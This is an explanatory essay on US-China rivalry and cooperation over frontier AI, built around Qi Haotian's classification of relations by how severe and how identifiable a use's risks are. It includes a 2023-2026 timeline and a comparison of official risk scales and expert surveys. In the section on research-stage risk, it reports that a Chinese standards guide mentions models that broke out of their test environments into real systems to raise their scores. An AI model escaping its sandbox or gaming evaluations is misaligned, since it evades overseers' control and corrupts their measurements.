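# Competition and cooperation between states over frontier AI: classifying relations by risk

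## What states compete and cooperate over in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that developers build on them. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, from writing software to summarising intelligence reports. Which models qualify as frontier changes quickly. Governments care who leads the field because the same model can be useful to an army, a bank and a hospital. The United States and China dominate, and other governments have to decide how far to depend on either.

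### What governments want from it

Military advantage is the most obvious aim. Qi Haotian's *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026) places AI at the core of both countries' plans to modernise their armed forces. The United States wants to keep its military edge in future wars, and China sees AI as one way to make the People's Liberation Army a world-class force by mid-century. Some uses are routine, such as logistics and training. Others shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it, or combine reports from many sources so that commanders can decide faster. Qi expects this speed to bring danger as well as advantage, because an isolated incident could escalate before commanders can control it.

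Estimates of the economic gain vary widely. Chatham House, a London policy institute, cites an International Monetary Fund forecast that AI will eventually affect almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide. It also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add only about 0.5 percent over ten years to total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital). These figures measure different things, so both could be right. But Chatham House thinks the main prize in US-Chinese competition is "superintelligence", a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field and would give its owner an advantage no rival could match. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that it could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving with size, as many leaders of AI companies believe they will, but that other researchers are more sceptical. A government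 that expects superintelligence soon has reason to accept risks it would refuse if it expected only a small gain in productivity.

Governments also want to control the advanced chips, data centres, large amounts of electricity and skilled people needed to train and run frontier models. A country that controls a scarce input can charge others for it or withhold it. The research group Epoch AI describes the United States and China as competing at every stage, from semiconductor manufacturing to applications. The two countries have different strengths. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power in May 2025 and China about 15 percent, but China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers.

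States also compete over the rules for AI. A government whose standards spread abroad spares its own firms the cost of adapting to foreign ones. The United States has proposed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. China has its own Global AI Governance Initiative and wants states to write rules for military AI under the United Nations. Qi finds the two positions close in spirit, which suggests that the two countries are competing partly over whose text and forum others adopt. The European Union has gone further towards binding law with its AI Act, but according to Chatham House, the "Brussels effect", in which other countries copy European standards, has yet to appear in AI.

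### The parties, and the firms that own the technology

The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies, and its current administration prefers to shield them from regulation. Chatham House sees no incentive for Washington to bind them through an international agreement when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept an agreement with inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model.

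The European Union regulates AI more than it builds it. Segal counts three notable European models in 2024, compared with forty American and fifteen Chinese ones. According to Chatham House, pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and the desire for growth have since moved European policy away from safety and towards competitiveness.

Segal groups the EU with the "middle powers", which also include the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea. These governments hope to become strong in one part of the AI supply chain, such as chips or energy, and to gain by spreading AI through their economies even if they never build the best model. Many of them speak of AI sovereignty, meaning control over their own chips, data centres and models. Segal doubts they can get it, because if AI begins to speed up AI research, the followers may never catch up. Poorer countries mostly want access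 to what the leaders have. The United States has gathered partners into a coalition called Pax Silica, based more on supply-chain security and economic advantage than on shared democratic values.

Companies own most of the technology. In the United States, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build the leading models, Nvidia and Taiwan's TSMC supply the chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide the data centres. In China, Huawei makes AI chips, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai among the strongest model developers. Governments spend far less on AI than companies do. The US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI had passed $109 billion in 2024. Chatham House cites an industry estimate of $527 billion for the largest cloud companies'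 capital spending in 2026. The EU set aside €1 billion to enforce and implement its AI Act. Regulators with such budgets depend heavily on what developers choose to tell them, which limits what one government can credibly promise another about the models its companies build.

Companies also do not always do what their governments want. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Segal thinks the relationship between government and companies is steadier in China. Chinese firms and the state do not always share interests either, but the Communist Party sets the long-term strategy, and a policy of "military-civil fusion" speeds the transfer of useful civilian technology to the army.

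### Who leads

The United States leads, but the size of its lead depends heavily on how it is measured. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. CAISI (2026), a US government testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier that April. The gap in test scores looks tiny. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported in October 2026 that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at around 3 percent, down from 9 percent in May. The same article cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7 percent as early as March. These two respectable measures disagreed widely that spring, so a single percentage deserves little trust.

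Two countries' AI models can be close in overall ability but far apart in a particular skill. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had outranked a recent Anthropic flagship on a popular leaderboard. But a joint British and American government test, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found the same model well below the latest leading systems at cyber tasks.

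### Terms for the relations between them

States compete when each tries to get ahead of the other or gain at its expense. The clearest example is the race to build stronger models. The United States and China have kept racing even while voicing concern about the risks, as the Associated Press reported in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (September 2026).

States cooperate when they adjust their conduct to one another because each expects to be better off. Qi (2025), in *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"), distinguishes negative from positive cooperation. Negative cooperation aims only to prevent a shared harm. In November 2024, for instance, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, without offering to build anything together. The idea behind such cooperation, as Xiao (2026) puts it in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, is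 that the two countries may never be partners in AI but share a responsibility not to bring about a catastrophe together. In positive cooperation, the parties develop or gain something jointly. In September 2024, for example, a Chinese industry alliance for intelligent transport and its European counterpart renewed an agreement to work on new technology and explore common standards.

It is not always clear at first whether a new arrangement will be competitive or cooperative. According to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a Tsinghua University publication, the US and Chinese heads of state agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a government dialogue on AI. The dialogue could become either, depending on its agenda.

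An arms race is a military competition in which each side builds up its strength in response to the other. Qi sees this in military AI, where one side fields a new system, the other feels pressure to catch up and spends at least as much, and both may "win the race but lose security."

One possible cause of such a race is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. Suppose a country improves its AI-assisted reconnaissance to get earlier warning of an attack. Its rival may fear that the same sensors could find its nuclear missiles, and respond by building more missiles. This can happen even if neither country wants a conflict. Qi thinks the US-Chinese case is worse than the textbook one, because each country also hopes to use AI to change the balance in its own favour. If so, reassurance alone would not end the race.

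Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Anthropic's Claude, for example, is a commercial product, but Segal notes that it was supporting US military operations in Iran even as the Pentagon penalised Anthropic. Dual use makes trade in AI awkward because a seller can rarely be sure which use the buyer intends.

One response is export control, a legal limit on what firms may sell or transfer abroad. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

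Countries that decouple go further, cutting or reducing their economic and technical ties to depend less on each other. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) urged the United States to move toward decoupling from Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. American businesses already use these models widely because they are cheap and work well. The chairmen compared them to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that spread through American telephone networks before the government acted, and called for an American alternative.

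### Qi Haotian's question

These terms describe what states do, but they do not explain why, or under what conditions, two governments race in one use of AI and work together in another. Qi, an associate professor at Peking University's School of International Studies, took up that problem in a 2025 article, published in Chinese in that year's third issue of the bimonthly international politics journal 国际政治研究. According to Peking University's *Qi Haotian*, Qi mainly researches military technology, conflict management and social science methods. Qi argues that the form of relation depends largely on two properties of the risk in the particular use of AI, namely how severe the harm could be and how readily someone could identify the risk by testing, audit or monitoring. Rating each property higher or lower gives four types of relation, which range from joint development to racing and confrontation.

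Qi's theory includes large technology companies and the European Union as well as states, because they too have AI capabilities and policies of their own. So much of the technology is in private hands that a theory about governments alone would miss many important decisions. Qi does not think that risk alone can fully explain these relations, which also depend on geopolitics and leaders' judgement. Qi criticises American restrictions at length and presents Chinese policy much as Beijing does, but the two properties of risk do not depend on that view of who is to blame, so readers who reject it can still use them.

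An analyst applies the theory to one narrow relation at a time, such as "the United States and China on AI in nuclear command". "The United States and China on AI" is too broad to rate. The analyst rates the risk on the two properties and places the relation in one of the four types, then tests that classification against what the parties have to gain and against other explanations of their behaviour. If the classification holds up, the analyst chooses a measure that fits, such as a crisis hotline, a common standard or a trade restriction.

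## Why a single scale from rivalry to cooperation fails

Many people place two countries' relations over AI on a single scale from rivalry to cooperation, which saves them from examining each use of AI separately. Two observers can easily put the same event at opposite ends of this scale. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, judged in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) that strategic competition was unchanged, while Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for US-Chinese cooperation on AI promising.

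### The case for calling it a race

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) traces the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in Wired. An "AI race" can simply mean that two countries are trying to build better AI. "Cold war" adds the claim that the other country threatens national security seriously enough to justify exceptional measures.

American officials of both parties hold some version of this view. The first Trump administration named China a strategic competitor in 2017, the Biden administration kept the idea, and the second Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Chinese officials reject talk of a new cold war as an American smear, but Chinese military experts describe AI-enabled combat as a focal point of competition between major powers.

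The argument for treating AI as a security matter starts from the fact that it has both civilian and military uses. Software also spreads more easily than missiles, and nobody knows yet which military uses will matter most, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. He and Heeks cite the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who warned in 2018 that the United States could take its superiority for granted and repeat the Royal Navy's mistake with the aircraft carrier.

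Realists, who start from the fact that no authority stands above states, have a more general argument. Kenneth Waltz wrote in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that when an insecure state considers a deal, it asks who will gain more, because its partner could later use the larger gain against it. Joseph Grieco turned this concern with relative gains into a formula in 1988:

U = V − k(W − V)

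Here V is what the state gains, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much the state minds the gap between them. U is what the deal is worth to the state after allowing for that gap. Suppose a joint AI project would bring the United States 4 and China 6. The project is worth 4 to the United States if k is 0, 2 if k is 1, and −2 if k is 3. In the last case, the United States refuses the project even though it would have gained from it.

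Realists also explain cooperation, arguing that it can serve rivalry. In May 2026 Washington authorised ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to IntelliNews' *Washington approves Nvidia sales as Trump visits Beijing* (2026). Beijing held up the purchases. In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials had been debating whether such chips would deepen China's dependence on American technology. If they would have, the sale would have strengthened the United States even though it looked like a concession.

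But relative gains matter less for some agreements than for others. If an agreement would spare each side a disaster that does 100 units of harm, then V and W are both 100, the gap is zero, and the agreement is worth 100 however large k is, so even a deeply suspicious state should want it. Gains are less equal in real cases. A limit on autonomous weapons, for example, is a greater loss to whichever side builds them better. Grieco also expected k to be higher between adversaries than between allies, and higher in security than in trade. An analyst who accepts this theory therefore still has to judge each issue separately.

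If two states cared only about their position relative to each other, one's gain would be the other's loss, and no agreement could please both. Yet the United States and China keep signing agreements. A realist can reply, sometimes correctly, that both may be gaining on third countries or that each thinks it got the better of the other. But if restrictions count as rivalry and agreements count as disguised rivalry, no event could show the realist's theory to be wrong.

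### The case that no state can manage AI alone

At the other end of the scale, some people think the contest is largely a misunderstanding. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that can make many countries richer at once. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods is in components, and no country builds AI alone, because it depends on chips, cables and power equipment from many places. The essay suggests that people see American and Chinese companies competing for market share and wrongly assume that the two countries must be competing in the same way.

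The other half of the argument is that states share some dangers. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), lists four fears that recur in very different political systems: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help for terrorists who want biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that their operators cannot control. Good domestic AI laws could not keep a pathogen out of a country.

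Much of this evidence shows governments thinking alike, which is different from cooperating. South Korea's AI law and a Chinese technical framework both single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ computing operations, but the two governments could have chosen similar thresholds without either adjusting its conduct to the other's. GCSP also expects the powers to keep competing for chips and capital.

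Shared danger can push a government toward both cooperation and rivalry, as the release of Anthropic's Mythos model did in China. Lee writes that Chinese officials first suspected American hype, then began to worry that American firms would keep powerful cyber tools to themselves while Chinese networks stayed exposed. This worry gave Beijing a reason to discuss safeguards, but Lee also expects Beijing to speed up its own work on AI agents.

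### What happened between 2023 and 2026

The table below sets the main US-Chinese meetings that dealt with AI or the chip dispute beside restrictions from about the same weeks.

| Period | Cooperative steps | Competitive steps |
|---|---|---|
| Oct–Nov 2023 | 15 Nov: Biden and Xi meet in California and agree to hold government talks on AI | 17 Oct: US tightens its limits on AI chip exports |
| May 2024 | 14 May: officials hold those talks in Geneva | 14 May: US announces a doubling of its tariff on Chinese semiconductors, to 50 percent |
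| Nov–Dec 2024 | 16 Nov: Biden and Xi, in Lima, affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons | 2 Dec: US restricts exports of the fast memory that AI chips need; 3 Dec: China bans exports of gallium and germanium to the US |
| Oct–Nov 2025 | 30 Oct: Trump and Xi meet in South Korea and agree on a trade truce | 9 Oct: China announces wider controls on rare earths |
| Apr–May 2026 | 14–15 May: Beijing summit revives government talks on AI | Late April: US halts sales of chip-making tools to a major Chinese chipmaker; 31 May: US moves to close a loophole in its chip controls |
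| June–Aug 2026 | Both governments prepare for Xi's visit to Washington | June: Pentagon expands its blacklist of Chinese firms; July and August: new trade and technology curbs |
| Sept–Oct 2026 | 23–25 Sept: Washington summit sets up an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Oct: US orders civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products |
| Nov 2026 | 19 Nov: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and agree to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | 19 Nov: new US chip curbs take effect |
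| Dec 2026 | Mid-Dec: Trump and Xi due to meet again, at the G20 in Miami | The trade truce expires on 10 Jan unless the two sides extend it |

On the Monday of the week Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced new curbs on Chinese access to advanced chips. On Tuesday, Beijing accused Washington of using national security as a pretext and promised to take any necessary countermeasures, according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). On Wednesday, Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, as Ng reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The leaders held their talks on Thursday, the same day the curbs took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

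The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the agreement on military AI in an interview on the Friday. He also said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He saw no contradiction because he considered the agreement separate from the competition. An analyst using a single scale would have to move the score towards rivalry on Monday and back towards cooperation on Thursday. If the two moves cancelled out, the score would be the same as if neither event had happened.

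A single scale fails even for chips alone, because Washington was loosening one control while tightening others. In late April 2026, the US government ordered American toolmakers to stop supplying several plants owned by Hua Hong, a large Chinese chipmaker, according to FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026). News that it had cleared the H200 sales came in mid-May. On 31 May, it moved to close a loophole that may have let Chinese firms obtain better chips through their operations abroad, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026). The summit did not address chip controls. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to China's progress towards making its own chips, which had made relief from American curbs less urgent.

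Some restrictions may have come because a summit was near. Yang's *Will Donald Trump's China squeeze for summit leverage actually work?* (2026) treats the technology curbs and tariffs of July 2026 as pressure ahead of Xi's visit, and reports analysts' warnings that they could sour it. A Heritage Foundation article notes more "competitive actions" shortly before the Beijing summit, including a White House memo that accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. Chance could explain some of this timing, since restrictions were so frequent in 2026 that some would have fallen near any summit. But if even a few restrictions were bargaining moves, they were part of the same negotiation as the agreements, and it makes little sense to score them as opposites on a single scale.

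Both governments also seem able to tolerate a good deal of this friction. In August, as each side imposed curbs on the other, analysts quoted in The Star's *Will latest trade 'speed bump' slow China-US ties* (2026) said that only a major action or a breach of core interests could stop the September summit, which went ahead.

### Allies, companies and scientists

Allies are also hard to place on a single scale. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan cooperate in that all three restrict exports of advanced chip-making tools to China. But the restrictions lose Dutch and Japanese toolmakers Chinese customers, and the Dutch and Japanese governments have often been reluctant to go as far as the United States wants. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would give the two countries 150 days to align their controls with American ones, according to Creative Collaboration's *China sharpens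 criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing* (2026).

South Korea had a similar quarrel with Washington in 2025. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Makes it Harder for SK Hynix, Samsung to Make Chips* reports that the US government revoked the authorisations that had let the two Korean companies receive American equipment at their Chinese factories. Allies had also protested against the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

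The Dutch and American governments cooperate against China, and their disputes are mostly about who should bear the cost of competing with it. A scale that rates only the relationship between the two governments leaves out China, which is the reason for both the cooperation and the disputes.

Companies and researchers often act independently of their governments. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Qualcomm and Huawei agreed to license each other's patents in AI and other fields, and Amazon began offering a model from China's Zhipu to its cloud customers. Later that month, the US government announced an order to remove DeepSeek from civilian agencies. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in stories of cooperation, but its article also reports the order.

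American and Chinese scientists still write many papers together. Stanford University's 2023 AI Index found that the yearly number of US-Chinese AI collaborations had roughly quadrupled since 2010 and was higher than for any other pair of countries, though growth had slowed to about 2 percent in 2021, the last year counted. Wired found that authors from American and Chinese institutions worked together on 134 of 4,497 papers (3.0 percent) at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2024 and on 141 of 5,290 (2.7 percent) in 2025. One conference is a narrow sample, but these figures don't fit either a scientific cold war or a growing partnership.

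### What the word "race" does to policy

Critics of the race framing think it does harm whether or not it is accurate. In a review of 62 academic publications and a selection of policy documents, He and Heeks found three main complaints. Some critics say the framing exaggerates China's abilities. Others say it serves technology companies and defence contractors, because a government that fears losing a race is less likely to regulate them. The third complaint is that each side uses the other's military spending to justify its own, and that joint research and regulation become harder to defend.

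The Bennett School is more worried about countries other than the two great powers. If their governments see AI as a contest between those two, they may think their main decision is which side to join. The School's essay recommends that they instead work out which foreign suppliers they depend on and where they have strengths of their own. It criticises Britain for choosing AI as a growth industry while signalling that the government will go easier on the dominant technology companies, which makes it harder for new British firms to enter the market.

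These arguments are plausible, but a literature review cannot measure how much describing AI as a race has changed what governments do. The US might have restricted chip exports in 2022 even if nobody had described AI that way.

The complaint about exaggeration is also weaker now than when it was made. One critic in He and Heeks's review pointed out that the United States had produced 61 notable machine-learning models and China only 15, but by 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind. Some critics in the review also accept that the cold-war story rests partly on "genuine security concerns and important unknowns."

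A race can be real even if people overuse the word. During the Cold War, American officials based policy on a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap". Both gaps turned out to be fictional, but the nuclear arms race was real, and each side ended up with tens of thousands of warheads. Two countries can also race in one field and not in another. "Cold war" is harder to defend than "race" as a description of US-China relations. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little, whereas Washington and Beijing are arranging to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods, and Bessent says the United States does not want to decouple.

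### What a single score loses

Suppose an analyst rates relations from −5 for open hostility to +5 for close partnership. The United States and China might get −4 for chips and +4 for keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons. Their average would be zero, the same as for two countries that have no dealings with each other in AI. Averaging across different uses of AI loses the separate scores that a chip exporter or a nuclear planner would need.

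A single scale also fails because negative and positive cooperation move the score in the same direction. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists tariff cuts and a channel for AI incidents among the results of the September summit. The channel is negative cooperation because its purpose is to prevent harm. The tariff cuts are positive because both sides hope to profit from them.

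Fear can increase negative cooperation. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war. A government that mistakes such a channel for a sign of friendship may expect joint research to follow. A government that sees the channel as a favour to a rival may close it when trade talks go badly, just when an accident could be hardest to contain.

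A single score can also stay the same while the relation changes. If the score for chips fell from −2 to −4 in a year and the score for crisis communication rose from +2 to +4, the average would be zero at both the start and the end of the year. Nor does a score show when agreements expire. Fortune (2025) reported that China would suspend its October 2025 export controls for one year, and *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) gives 10 January as the date the extended truce runs out. A company deciding where to buy rare earths next spring needs that date more than it needs last year's average.

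Some analysts score competition and cooperation on separate scales, so both can be high at once. This method can represent a week like the one in Shenzhen. But a high cooperation score could mean a hotline or a shared laboratory, and the analyst would still have to find out which use of AI the score came from.

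## Choosing what to classify and rating how much harm it could do

An analyst using Qi's theory first has to choose a relation narrow enough to rate, because no single rating of harm could be right for both music apps and missile targeting. Even "the United States and China on military AI" is too broad, since armies use AI to order spare parts as well as to find targets.

### A usable unit

Qi compares risks by technology, field of use and stage of deployment. Adding the parties gives a unit to classify with four parts: two named parties, one technology, one use and one stage. Three stages are usually enough: research (building and testing a system), deployment (bringing it into service) and operation (running it day to day).

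One case to classify might be relations between the United States and China over image recognition software that is already in operation and spots crop disease in drone photographs. If the software misses an outbreak, farmers may lose part of a harvest. A second case might differ only in use, with the software picking out military targets instead. The countries, the technology and the stage are the same, and the two systems might even share much of their code. But the risk is higher in the second case because a mistake could kill people, and if they were the other country's soldiers, it could start a war.

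The rating can also depend on which states are involved. If American targeting software mistakenly targeted a Dutch ship, people could die, but the two allies would be very unlikely to go to war over it. The same mistake with a Chinese ship could lead to conflict between two nuclear powers.

The stage matters because targeting software does no direct harm while engineers test it on old footage. But some research can do harm. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a guide from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, mentions models that broke out of their test environments and into real systems to improve their scores. An analyst who rates research on such models has to include the damage they could do by escaping.

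An analyst can sensibly stop dividing uses when another division would no longer change the rating. Separating wheat disease from rice disease wouldn't change it, but separating software that recommends songs from software that recommends political news might. It also helps to write down the unit being classified before looking at how the two governments behave, because the analyst may otherwise be tempted to redraw it until the theory fits.

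Some decisions, such as whether to sell AI chips abroad, cover many uses. In such cases, the analyst has to rate the most harmful use that the seller cannot rule out.

### What counts as higher or lower risk

Qi defines risk level as the extent of the harm that an AI technology and its uses could do.

Higher-risk uses could cause severe losses or a catastrophe. In defence, a wrong decision or a system failure could lead to conflict. In critical infrastructure, a fault or an attack could stop a power grid, a water supply or a traffic system. Qi also lists medical errors, leaks of health or financial records, self-driving vehicles that spread before roads and laws are ready for them, and deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio) on a scale that could damage a society or its foreign relations.

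Lower-risk uses can still matter a great deal to the people they affect, but regulators, engineers or emergency services can usually contain the damage, and it seldom threatens national security. Qi's lower-risk category includes shopping recommendations, supply chains and stock control, education, recruitment, games, music and household automation. Qi accepts that school software can leak pupils' data and hiring software can be biased, but expects regulation and greater openness to limit both problems.

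This description of lower risk combines how bad the harm is with how easily people can contain it. A grid controller with a working manual override is less dangerous than one without. Analysts should therefore say which safeguards they assumed in a rating, or two of them may disagree only because one assumed an override.

### Why the rating leaves out probability

Many risk assessors multiply the size of a harm by its probability to get an expected loss. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks in roughly this way. Qi instead rates only the severity of the harm.

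Ranking uses of AI by expected loss can give very different results from ranking them by severity. Suppose one use has a 1 percent chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, and another has a 50 percent chance of doing 20 units. Both have an expected loss of 10, so they rank equally by that measure. If the chance of the smaller harm rises to 60 percent, its expected loss becomes 12 and the second use ranks higher. By severity, the first use is fifty times worse in both cases. A government may reasonably care more about severity here, because it can recover from repeated losses of 20 but perhaps not from a single loss of 1,000.

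Qi leaves out probability because it overlaps with risk identifiability, the other property in the theory. Suppose one system in ten has a fault that would do 1,000 units of harm. If testers catch nine faults in ten, one system in a hundred enters service with the fault, and the expected loss per system is 10 units. If they catch only one in ten, nine systems in a hundred do, and the expected loss is 90. The harm from the fault is 1,000 in both cases. An analyst who used expected loss as the risk level would rate the second case higher because the fault is harder to identify, then count the same difficulty again when rating identifiability. Leaving out probability avoids this double counting, though it does not prove that the two ratings are independent.

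Rating uses of AI by how much harm they could do, regardless of probability, also has a drawback. With enough imagination, anyone can think of a way for almost any use to end in disaster. For example, a music app could leak the location of a general, who is then assassinated. If every such story counted, every use would be rated higher risk and the rating would be useless. The analyst therefore needs to set out a credible path to the harm, in which each step has happened before or has worked in a test. This requirement takes some account of probability, but only to exclude far-fetched scenarios.

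### Scales that governments already use

An analyst can borrow from official scales, but they measure different things. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), a law firm's briefing, lists the four tiers of the European Union's AI Act as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, each with its own requirements. Unacceptable uses are illegal. An amendment in force since July 2026 also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay changes when companies must comply and is not a judgment of how much harm their systems could do.

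China's first AI safety governance framework, from 2024, sorted risks by kind but did not grade them. TC260 added principles for grading in the 2025 version, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. In the current version, published in September 2026, TC260 grades a risk by where people use the system, how capable it is and how widely they use it, then matches the response to the grade. The document is guidance, and Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, compares it to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company, in an interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

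The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework in 2023 that has no fixed tiers. NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how serious it would be, and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

Software that ranks job applicants shows how far these methods can diverge:

| Method | Rating of hiring software | Main reason |
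|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High risk | It can affect a person's livelihood and rights |
| China's framework 3.0 | Depends on the system | A national job site would probably get a higher grade than one small firm |
| NIST framework | No set rating | Each organisation judges its own case |
| Qi | Lower risk | People can limit the bias, and it seldom affects national security |

The European rating makes sense for a law that protects individuals, but Qi's is better suited to relations between states, because biased hiring in one country rarely alarms another's government. Qi's rating may still understate the domestic harm. One expert consulted by Saeri and colleagues was sure that unintentional AI bias in areas such as recruitment, insurance and lending would cost more than $2 billion a year in total.

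Autonomous weapons have the opposite problem. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so it assigns these weapons no risk tier, even though they are far from low risk. Official lists can also include a government's grievances. TC260 counts other countries' export controls among the safety risks of AI because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. That may be a real danger to Chinese companies, but the US government would be unlikely to list it.

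### What 272 experts thought

The survey by Saeri and colleagues offers a more detailed scale and some evidence of how much informed people disagree when they use one. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, took part between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds.

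The researchers asked experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. Each expert rated only the risks in fields they knew, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The researchers described each level for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | People | Money | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
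| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a brief local disruption |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | A city-wide power cut |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | A nationwide internet blackout |
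| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Several countries lose power |

A loss of $50 billion fits no level in the money column. The researchers had raised the threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion because some risks already cost more than that each year. They also warn that a level may not represent the same amount of harm in each column. The permanent loss of democracy worldwide, for example, counts as level 5, but its harm might be closer to that of 100 million deaths than 1 million.

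Assuming governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts gave three risks the highest average rating, 3.49 out of 5: dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competitive pressure to release systems too early, and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power followed at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. These gaps are too small to mean much. The experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 differed more between risks, at 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks and 13 percent for false information.

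The experts spread their points according to how likely each level of harm was, so the averages reflect probability as well as severity. Neither figure is therefore a risk level in Qi's sense. The descriptions of the five levels are more useful to an analyst than the ranking.

The experts' typical scores were close to "substantial", but they disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe was, especially for risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing goals of their own. Some thought such systems could quickly cause a disaster, and others found the idea implausible with current designs. When asked which three risks worried them most, the experts gave widely varied answers, and the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 27 percent.

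The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some experts volunteered, and specialists tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records. About 79 percent of the panel came from Europe or North America and 8 percent from Asia, so the results are a poor guide to how officials in Beijing would rate the same risks. Two governments can rate the same use of AI differently, and that disagreement itself affects their relations.

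### Turning five levels into two

Qi's scale has only two levels, so an analyst has to decide where to divide them. The line between "substantial" and "severe" is a natural place, because harm above it is large enough to become a national emergency. But the classification of the survey's 24 risks depends heavily on how the analyst applies that line. If the analyst uses the average ratings, all 24 fall in the lower level, because the highest average, 3.49, rounds down to 3. If a 10 percent chance of catastrophe were enough to put a risk in the higher level, 18 would qualify. With a threshold of 5 percent, all 24 would, even if governments and companies took reasonable precautions.

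The 24 risks are hard to rate partly because they are so broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both a state's autonomous weapons programme and one person misusing a chatbot. It is easier to rate a specific use by specific parties at a specific stage. The analyst can ask whether that use could credibly lead to severe harm or to a crisis between the two governments, and rate the risk higher if so.

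In the survey, precautions lowered the estimated chance that weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe from 21 to 12 percent. This is another reason to state which safeguards a rating assumes.

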